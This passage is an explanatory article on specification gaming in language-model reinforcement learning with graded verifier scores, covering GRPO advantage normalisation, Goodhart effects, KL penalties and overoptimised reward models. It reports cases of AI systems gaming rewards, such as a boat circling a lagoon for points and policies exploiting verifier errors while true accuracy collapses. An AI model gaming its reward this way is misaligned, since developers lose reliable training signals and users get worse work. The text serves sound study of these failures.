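# Specification gaming when AI systems are trained on continuous scores from imperfect verifiers

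## What is specification gaming, and what changes when the reward is a score?

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). Many researchers call it reward hacking. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system attempts a task, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The designer wants good work, but the adjustments depend only on the reward, so if a poor attempt can earn a high reward, training may push the system towards it.

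The standard example of specification gaming is a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect racing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the program instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

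The game counted the targets correctly, and the learning algorithm maximised its reward as designed. Krakovna and colleagues trace the fault to reward shaping, which means rewarding steps on the way to a goal as well as the goal itself. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward, and in the lagoon circling earned more than racing. Rewarding the outcome directly can also fail. In another of their cases, a simulated arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

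Both results are failures for someone who wants stacked blocks, but they are arguably good news for someone testing learning algorithms, because the program found a new way to reach the stated objective. Krakovna and colleagues add that a small flaw in the specification may do no harm under a weak algorithm, which never finds the loophole, but a lot of harm under a strong one. The wording of the objective therefore matters more as training methods improve.

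### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

The boat had to be steered from moment to moment, but the set-up for a language model is usually simpler because one prompt and one response make a complete attempt, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The training program takes a prompt from a dataset and samples several responses from the policy. A verifier then assigns each response a reward. Anything that assigns these rewards counts as a verifier, whether it is a program, a set of tests, a learned reward model or another language model acting as judge. The training program then updates the model's internal weights to make well-rewarded responses more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so, and repeats the cycle with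 new prompts. Because the policy begins as a capable pretrained model, designers often add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

Much recent work makes the update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of *G* responses to the same prompt, with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of response *i* is

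$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward (*μ*), with the result divided by the group's standard deviation (*σ*), which measures how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* used a group of 64 responses for each question and assigned each response's advantage to every token (word or piece of a word) in it.

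For example, if four responses earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The response that earned 3 is average for its group, so it is neither reinforced nor discouraged. Multiplying all four rewards by ten does not change the advantages. If the reward is instead pass or fail and only the last response passes, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, regardless of how close they came to passing. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

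The formula has no term for true quality, meaning how well a response does what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, conclude that with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. GRPO also amplifies mistakes when the reward is graded, but how strongly depends on how high the mistaken score is.

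### Where continuous scores come from

Pass-or-fail rewards are familiar in mathematics and programming. A checker compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. A continuous score is a reward that can fall anywhere in a range. It usually comes from a measurement, a learned reward model, or a judge model that applies a rubric.

Measurement is the most direct of these. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. The reward was one divided by the run time, or zero if the kernel failed its validity checks. Packing problems are scored in a similar way. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of computer science problems with no known best solution, includes a task in which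 a program must fit irregular blocks into as small a grid as possible. The evaluator first checks that no blocks overlap or stick out, then scores the share of the grid they fill. A human expert reached 87 percent and the model GPT-5 reached 47 percent. Both packings were valid, so a validity check alone would have given them the same score.

Designers seldom feed the raw measurement straight into training. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes tasks that each come with a working baseline and a target. If the baseline measures *b*, the target *t* and the candidate *m*, then for a quantity that should go up the reward is

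$$R(m) = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{m-b}{t-b}\right)$$

A candidate that falls below the baseline scores 0, one halfway between the baseline and the target scores 0.5, and one that passes the target scores 1, the maximum.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026), a paper on kernels for AMD chips, uses a reward that sums several parts. A kernel receives 0.4 if it compiles and another 1.0 if its output matches a reference. For a speed-up of *s* times, it also receives 0.375 × (log₂ *s*)², up to a limit of 1.5. Doubling the speed therefore adds 0.375, and quadrupling it adds the full 1.5. Like many practical rewards, this one combines pass-or-fail checks with a graded term.

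A learned reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers commonly train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, Skywork V1, on a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, scored −1.3. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles and is an equally correct answer, scored −19.3, below the wrong answer Jack Sock at −18.8. The scores have no natural zero, and only comparisons between them matter in training. They also rank nearly every pair of responses, including pairs between which the designer has no preference, a trait the paper calls oversensitivity.

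A judge model is a language model prompted to grade responses, often using a rubric, a written list of criteria for the response at hand. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sort criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall, each with a weight. An essential criterion covers a critical fact or safety check, and a response that omits it is invalid. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge returns yes or no on every criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and a response that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of that weight.

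A rubric for a medical question might give weight 5 to naming the right drug, 3 to stating the dose and 2 to warning of an interaction. A response with the drug and the warning but no dose earns 7 out of 10, or 0.7. The total can therefore fall between 0 and 1 even though each criterion is judged pass or fail. Other designs also allow partial credit on each criterion. *EvoRS* (2026) instructs its judge to score each item between 0.0 and 1.0 according to how fully the response satisfies it, with a usual ceiling of 0.65 for generic answers.

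### Why designers use graded scores

Many goals in science and engineering have no pass mark. *K2-Horizon* gives the examples of a kernel that can always run faster, a material that can conduct better, and a numerical method that can reach a lower error. It is hard to say where a designer should set a pass mark for such goals. If it were 90 percent density in the packing task, neither the expert's solution nor GPT-5's would receive any reward. If it were 40 percent, both would pass, and training would not favor the denser one. Nobody knows the best possible packing, so the designer has no basis in the problem itself for choosing a better pass mark.

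Graded scores also help when success is rare. Early in training on a hard task, all the responses in a group may fail, and a pass-or-fail reward then gives them all the same score, so GRPO cannot learn from them. *AMDKernelVault* gives 0.4 for compiling to address this. If some kernels compile and others do not, their rewards differ and learning can begin. This is a form of reward shaping, and it carries some of the risk seen in the boat race. A correct kernel always outscores one that merely compiles, but in a group without any correct kernel, the ones that compile receive the positive advantage, and an empty kernel would score the same as one that is nearly correct.

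Some evidence suggests that the extra information helps. *DeepSeekMath* compared GRPO, using scores from a reward model, with a method that reinforced every correct answer equally. GRPO did better on two mathematics benchmarks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of grading, because GRPO also penalized poor answers and the other method did not.

A graded score also doesn't automatically give the most weight to what the designer values most. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of a kernel whose record run time is 2,000 microseconds. Reducing it to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but if the reward is the inverse of run time, it rises by only about 5 percent, so training for the highest average reward hardly distinguishes the two results. They changed the training objective to favour the best attempts. Others change the formula that turns the measurement into a reward. Both approaches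 require someone to decide how much an improvement should count, whereas a pass-or-fail reward only requires choosing the passing threshold.

### False positives, false negatives and errors of degree

With pass-or-fail rewards, verifiers make two kinds of mistakes. They accept responses that don't deserve credit (false positives) and reject responses that do (false negatives). Gupta and Joshi note that a checker that compares text character by character may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", a false negative, and that some judge models accept a response consisting of a single colon, a false positive. The false-positive rate is the share of undeserving responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of deserving responses that it rejects.

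When the reward is graded, each error also has a size. If *q* is the reward a response deserves for its true quality and *r* is the reward it gets, the error is *r* − *q*. A positive error over-credits the response, and a negative error under-credits it. In the imagined medical rubric, a judge that wrongly finds a dose in the response raises its reward from 0.7 to 1.0, over-crediting it by 0.3. If the judge also overlooks the warning, the reward falls to 0.8. Two of the three verdicts are then wrong, but the total is off by only 0.1. Measured quantities can also be wrong by varying amounts. For example, timing noise can make a kernel's measured run time too short, which over-credits the kernel. *AMDKernelVault* gives noisy timing as one reason for capping the reward for speed.

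The average size of a verifier's errors is a poor guide to their effect on training. A verifier that over-credits every response by 0.1 has the same average error as one that over-credits one response in ten by a full point. Under GRPO, the uniform error has no effect because subtracting the group mean cancels it. The concentrated error raises one response's score relative to the rest of its group, and training makes that response more likely. If the error occurs at random, it will favour some other response in the next group. The error is exploitable if a feature of the response triggers it and the policy produces that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

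All these definitions measure the verifier against what the designer intended, which may differ from what the designer wrote down. By that standard, the CoastRunners score was too high for every lap the boat made in the lagoon, even though the targets were counted correctly.

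## When does a higher score stop meaning better work?

For almost any imperfect score, some change in behaviour would raise the score while lowering true quality. How much harm this does depends largely on the verifier's errors on the highest-scoring responses, because training moves the policy towards those responses.

### Hackable scores

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Here one function is the score and the other is true quality, so the score is hackable if one policy could earn a higher average score than another while doing worse work.

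Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the reward is unhackable, because no set of rooms earns more than another while being worth less to the owner. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the reward is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

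The first reward is safe only because the robot never chooses at random whether to clean a room. If it could also clean the attic with probability one half and otherwise do nothing, that policy would earn an average reward of 0.5, while cleaning the kitchen would earn 0. But the owner would get an average value of 0.5 from that policy and 1 from a clean kitchen. Language models sample their responses, so they are like the robot that can choose at random.

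Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If every stochastic policy is available, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. A score is therefore hackable unless it is constant, and so gives training nothing to learn from, or ranks all policies correctly, and so has no errors that matter.

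The proof rests on the fact that a policy's average reward is linear in its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each situation. For a language model answering a single prompt, the visit counts are just the probabilities of the responses, and the average reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

where *π*(*y*) is the probability of response *y* and *r*(*y*) is its reward. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, policies with the same average score lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different averages are parallel. The same holds for true quality. If the two sets of surfaces tilt at different angles, a small step in the right direction goes up in score and down in quality. Such a step is missing only when the surfaces line up and both quantities increase in the same direction, and then they order all policies identically.

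A verifier that gives continuous scores can rank every response correctly and still give a higher average score to a policy that does worse work. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 0, 5 and 10, and the verifier scores them 0, 6 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average score of 6 and an average quality of 5. A policy that gives the worst response 45 percent of the time and the best one 55 percent of the time averages 5.5 for both score and quality. The first policy gets the higher score, although the second does better work on average. The spacing between scores has to be right as well as their order, and designers often choose that spacing for convenience.

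A weaker guarantee holds when the set of available policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues show that such a set always has some informative score that is unhackable without matching true quality exactly. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because both sets still contain small regions in which the policy can move in any direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the main theorem differently and adds a missing condition to the finite result, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The finite result applies to a developer choosing between ten saved versions of a model, but it guarantees only that some unhackable score exists, so the developer's own score may still be hackable.

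This definition of hackability is very strict because it counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely training is to reach it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what developers worry about. It applies to a score that correlates with true quality on the responses of a reference policy, usually the model before training. Such a score is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse work than the reference policy.

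Skalse and colleagues also suggest ignoring reversals below some tolerance, which gives a guarantee for continuous scores. If the verifier never misjudges a response by more than 0.1, a policy with a higher average score than another can be at most 0.2 worse in true quality. But the 0.1 limit has to hold for every response the policy might produce. Tests of a verifier usually measure its average error on ordinary responses, which may reveal little about its largest errors.

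### Why an extreme score can be mostly error

Suppose that a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If a response scores 4, what is its expected quality? Quality and error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each contributes half, and the answer is 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When quality *q* and error *e* are normal with mean 0, a score of *s* implies

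$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

With an error variance of 3, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 1. A designer who picks the highest-scoring response should expect its quality to fall short of its score, but it is still the right choice because expected quality rises with the score. Researchers call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

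Heavy-tailed errors behave differently. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as *x* grows. For example, Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom is bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does. The table gives the expected true quality at several scores when true quality follows a standard normal distribution.

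| Score | Normal error, variance 1 | Normal error, variance 3 | Heavy-tailed error, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a response that scores 20 is probably worse than one that scores 3. The last two columns have the same error variance, so the difference between them comes from the shape of the tail. Under a standard normal distribution, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9. A very high score therefore most likely comes from a good response combined with a large error, since quality or error alone would have to be even more extreme to produce it. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, an error of 10 is still about two-thirds as likely as an error of 9, so a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary response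 with a huge error. A timing fault that makes an average kernel appear a thousand times faster would be an error of this kind.

Light-tailed error is only reassuring if it is independent of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample in which quality is standard normal and the verifier scores responses exactly unless their quality is between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. But expected quality falls back to 0 as the score rises, because a score of 10 is much more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from a response whose quality is 10.

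A higher score can also mean worse work. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example of the strong form, in which poor responses tend to receive the largest errors and expected quality drops towards its minimum as the score rises. In this example, quality drops faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine how much harm a verifier's errors will do.

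### The KL penalty and catastrophic Goodhart

Developers also use the penalty on drift to contain verifier errors, on the assumption that the verifier is most reliable for familiar kinds of responses. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy *π* and a reference policy *π*₀ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

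The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its probability under the reference policy. Two identical policies have a divergence of 0. A policy that gives only the top-scoring 1 percent of the reference policy's responses, in their original proportions, has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Training with a KL penalty maximises the average score minus *β* times the divergence, where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by *e* to the power *r*(*y*)/*β*, where *r*(*y*) is the response's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

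Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean. In that case, for any average score, however high, and any limit on divergence, however small, some policy reaches that score while staying within the limit.

To build such a policy, leave almost all of the reference policy's behaviour alone and raise the total probability of responses scoring above a threshold *t* to *c*/*t*. These rare responses then contribute at least *c* to the average score. If the reference policy exceeds the threshold with probability *p*(*t*), the divergence is roughly

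$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{p(t)}$$

For a heavy tail such as *p*(*t*) = 1/*t*³, with *c* = 5 and a threshold of 1,000, the new policy gives an extreme response once in 200 attempts. Its average score rises by at least about 5, and its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.07 nats. Raising the threshold to one million makes extreme responses rarer, at one in 200,000 attempts, and reduces the divergence to about 0.00014 nats, with the same guaranteed gain. Under a normal tail, the logarithm in the divergence grows roughly with the square of *t*, so the divergence rises with the threshold.

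The higher average score brings no improvement in the work. If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference policy must have almost the same average quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It is milder than it sounds, because quality falls back to the reference policy's level but not necessarily below it.

The theorem requires the score to depend only on the finished response, as it usually does in language model training, but the error need not be independent of quality. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training might never find one. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the average quality of the optimal policy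 without limit. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability by one factor for quality and another for error, so when the two are independent, high quality makes a response more likely whatever its error.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores of random token sequences and of text from a chat model looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best one in 1 percent of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 and required more than 13 nats. This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for those two models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The result may not apply to raw measurements such as speed-ups, which may have quite different tails.

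A different penalty may help when scores are heavy-tailed. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which imposes a larger penalty for making rare responses much more common. They prove that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores, a fixed cap on Rényi divergence limits how far the average score can rise.

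### Overoptimisation of learned reward models

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a policy optimises a learned reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score. Both the proxy and gold scores were continuous.

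They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the original policy is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

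$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *α* reflects the early gains and *β* the later damage, and their values differ by method. (This *β* is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, so halving *β* doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

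Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality cannot produce this decline, because expected quality then always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in their own reward models, suggest that the errors depended on quality.

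In these experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve the gold score at that divergence, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings. The curves also leave out any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want, because the gold model is itself a proxy for people.

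Later work has kept the rise and fall but changed the account of what controls it. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one invites overoptimisation. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log *M* explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold score when the labels had no noise. The experiments clearly reject growth in proportion to *M* or its square root. For the smallest proxy,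 however, they could not separate the proposed law from growth in proportion to log *M*. They also reweighted or selected responses from a fixed pool and did not train a policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies for creative writing with language models as judges. The judges compared pairs of stories, so the feedback was a preference, not a continuous score. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered directly produced the better policy, as rated by the gold judge. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judges were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a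 poor guide to how well it worked in training.

### Bounded scores and limited training

Many continuous scores have a fixed range. Rubric totals run from 0 to 1, and *K2-Horizon* clips its rewards to the same interval. The hackability theorem still applies to these scores, because average reward is linear in visit counts whatever the range. The theorem on heavy tails does not apply, since a bounded score has no heavy tail and its average cannot grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as a way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that they can misstate a goal such as trading profit, where rare large gains and losses matter. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the inverse of run time as a reward, which is bounded only by the shortest time the timer can report.

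A bounded score can still reward an exploit more than honest work. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that with pass-or-fail rewards, the exact solution under a KL penalty leaves exploits with the same share of accepted responses to a prompt as in the reference policy. Every accepted response earns 1, so the probability of each grows by the same factor. With graded rewards, the factor is larger for responses with higher scores. Suppose the KL penalty coefficient *β* is 0.1, exploits score 1.0, honest responses score 0.6, and exploits start as 1 percent of all responses. The exact solution multiplies the odds of an exploit by *e*⁴, or about 55, which raises the share of exploits to about 36 percent.

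A limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy gives only partial protection. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that it keeps exploits rare if they were already rare in the reference policy and the limit is small. An exploit that appears in one in a million of the reference policy's responses can reach 10 percent of responses at a KL divergence of only about 1 nat. The best-of-*n* experiments by Gao and colleagues reached 10 nats.

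Several of these results also describe a limit, whereas real training stops at some point. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study best-of-*n* sampling in *Whether or Where?*, assuming that true quality is bounded and the error is independent of it. As *n* grows without limit, the selected response approaches the best possible quality if the error is normal. If the error's tail shrinks exponentially, quality levels off below the best. If the tail is heavy, quality eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen response, but this can happen very slowly. In one simulation with a mildly heavy-tailed error, quality was still rising at *n* = 512.

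The turning point can also come early. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers answers that are right or wrong but receive a continuous, normally distributed score. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, accuracy first improves with *n* and then declines. The turn comes at roughly

$$n \approx e^{g^2/2}$$

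where *g* is the gap between the two mean scores divided by the gap between the two standard deviations. Suppose right answers have a mean of 1 and wrong answers a mean of 0, and the standard deviation for right answers is 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the turn comes at about 7 samples. If it is 1.2, the turn comes at about 270,000, and most developers would never see it.

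Gui and colleagues found that such declines were rare in real data and occurred only in code generation. Their main public dataset had 32 responses per prompt, so it could not reveal faults that appear only among rarer responses. Reinforcement learning can reach those faults more easily than best-of-*n* sampling from a fixed policy, because each update changes which responses are common.

Group normalisation in GRPO limits how much a single extreme score can affect training. In a group of 64 responses, no advantage can exceed the square root of 63, or about 7.9, so an outlier of ten million has little more effect than an outlier of a thousand. But when one score is that extreme, the other 63 responses all receive an advantage of about −0.13, so the model learns almost nothing from the real differences in quality between them.

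## Does a finer score give the model more to exploit?

A finer score separates responses that a pass-or-fail reward would treat alike. The extra differences help training when they reflect quality, but the policy can exploit them when they reflect verifier error. GRPO can turn even a very small difference into a strong training signal.

### What graded scores add

Pass-or-fail rewards tend to give a model less to learn from as it improves, because in more groups of responses every response passes and the scores don't differ. *PAPO* (2026), a paper on combining rubrics with correctness checks, found that the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 percent while training Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time. The pass-or-fail reward also scored a careful derivation no higher than a guess that happened to be right.

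Graded scores can also give credit to some right answers that a strict checker rejects. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested several verifiers on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68 percent of the right ones. When any score of at least 1 counted as a pass, a learned reward model accepted 92 percent of the right answers but also 46 percent of the wrong ones.

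They also trained policies on that reward model's score alone. This worked on training problems that the rule-based checker could verify, and accuracy on a separate mathematics test settled at about 80 percent. On problems that the checker could not verify, the average reward climbed from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to below 20 percent at step 100 and close to zero at step 150.

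### How group normalisation magnifies small gaps

If four responses score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the mean is 0.8025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043, so the last response gets an advantage of about +1.73, the same as a single pass in a group with three fails. Scores of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.80 would give the same advantages, even though the gap is fifty times larger. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses in a group, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference.

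Small gaps stay small if the group also contains a large one. With scores of 0.20, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last response's advantage is only 0.04 higher than that of the middle two. The magnification happens when all the responses score nearly the same, which is also when the differences are most likely to be error. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking in image generators to it, because their reward models often give nearly identical scores to all the images in a group.

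The same thing happens when every attempt fails and only partial credit separates them. If the designer multiplies partial credit by a weight *λ*, the weight cancels, because scaling every reward in a group by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of failures, a weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a weight of 1, though a designer might choose 0.01 so that partial credit only breaks ties. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this and reports that lowering the weight doesn't change the update unless the weight reaches zero, as long as partial credit is the main source of variation in the group.

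*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) shows that a length penalty can severely damage a model's accuracy. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a length penalty of at most 0.3, so the shortest wrong answer scored higher than the other wrong ones. In a typical group of wrong answers, the rewards differed from their mean by at most about 0.12, and normalisation stretched this to about 1.4. Over four runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.5 percent to an average of 8 percent after 40 training steps, and its answers shrank to a few tokens. A maximum penalty of 0.1 led to a similar collapse.

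When Yu left out the division by the standard deviation, the same model finished at 71.8 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems finished at 0 percent with the division and 67.5 percent without it. These comparisons rest on single runs, apart from the four mentioned above, but both models finished higher without the division.

The harm also depended on which behaviour the small score differences rewarded. Accuracy did not collapse within 40 steps when the longest wrong answer scored best, or when wrong answers earned credit for correct formatting. Padding a response does not remove the answer, as cutting it to a few tokens does.

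Yu's other remedy was to ignore every group in which all the answers were right or all were wrong. Accuracy ended at 75.4 percent, but this gives up partial credit in the groups where it was meant to help most. Leaving out the division keeps partial credit and gives small gaps little weight, but it also removes the limit that normalisation places on outliers. A faulty score of ten million would then produce an enormous update unless the designer capped it. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) is a compromise that scores each response in two ways to estimate how reliable the scores are, then shrinks the advantages in groups where reliability is low.

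### Oversensitive reward models

Group normalisation would do less harm if equally good responses received equal scores. Learned reward models rarely give them equal scores, and the usual tests of reward models hardly measure this. Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures. Let *q* be true quality, *r* the reward model's score, and *ε* a tolerance below which two scores count as tied. For responses *a* and *b* to the same prompt,

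$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \mid q(a) > q(b)\big)$$

$$S(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \mid q(a) = q(b)\big)$$

Discriminative ability, *D*, is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than the tolerance. Specificity, *S*, is the probability that two equally good responses score within the tolerance of each other. Oversensitivity is 1 − *S*.

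The table applies these measures to the Wimbledon prompt, with the scores Skywork V1 gave to seven of the eight answers tested. The last column shows the rewards these seven would get from the merging method described below if the model's uncertainty about each score were about one point.

| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 score | Reward after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 2 |
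| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 2 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 1 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 1 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 1 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1's discriminative ability on this prompt is 83 percent, and both of its failures involve Farah. Its specificity is only 25 percent. If a GRPO group were the five correct answers in the table, Djokovic would get an advantage of +1.09 and Farah would get −1.40, although the designer has no preference between them. The policy would learn to name singles champions, or whatever else the reward model scores highly.

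Perfect discriminative ability does not rule this out. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that quality comes in whole-number levels and that the score is

$$r = s\,q + d + \eta$$

where *s* is the distance between levels, *d* is a constant and *η* is an error smaller than *s*/2 in size. Suppose *s* is 10 and *d* is 0. Poor answers (*q* = 0) then score between −5 and 5, and good ones (*q* = 1) between 5 and 15. Every good answer beats every poor one, so the model would score perfectly on a test that asks only which of two unequal responses is better. But two good answers almost never get the same score, and they can differ by nearly 10. The error is also a function of the response, so the policy may learn to produce the kinds of good answers that score 15.

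Raising the tolerance produces more ties but misses some real differences. If the errors are spread evenly over their range and *ε* is measured in units of *s*, then for neighbouring levels

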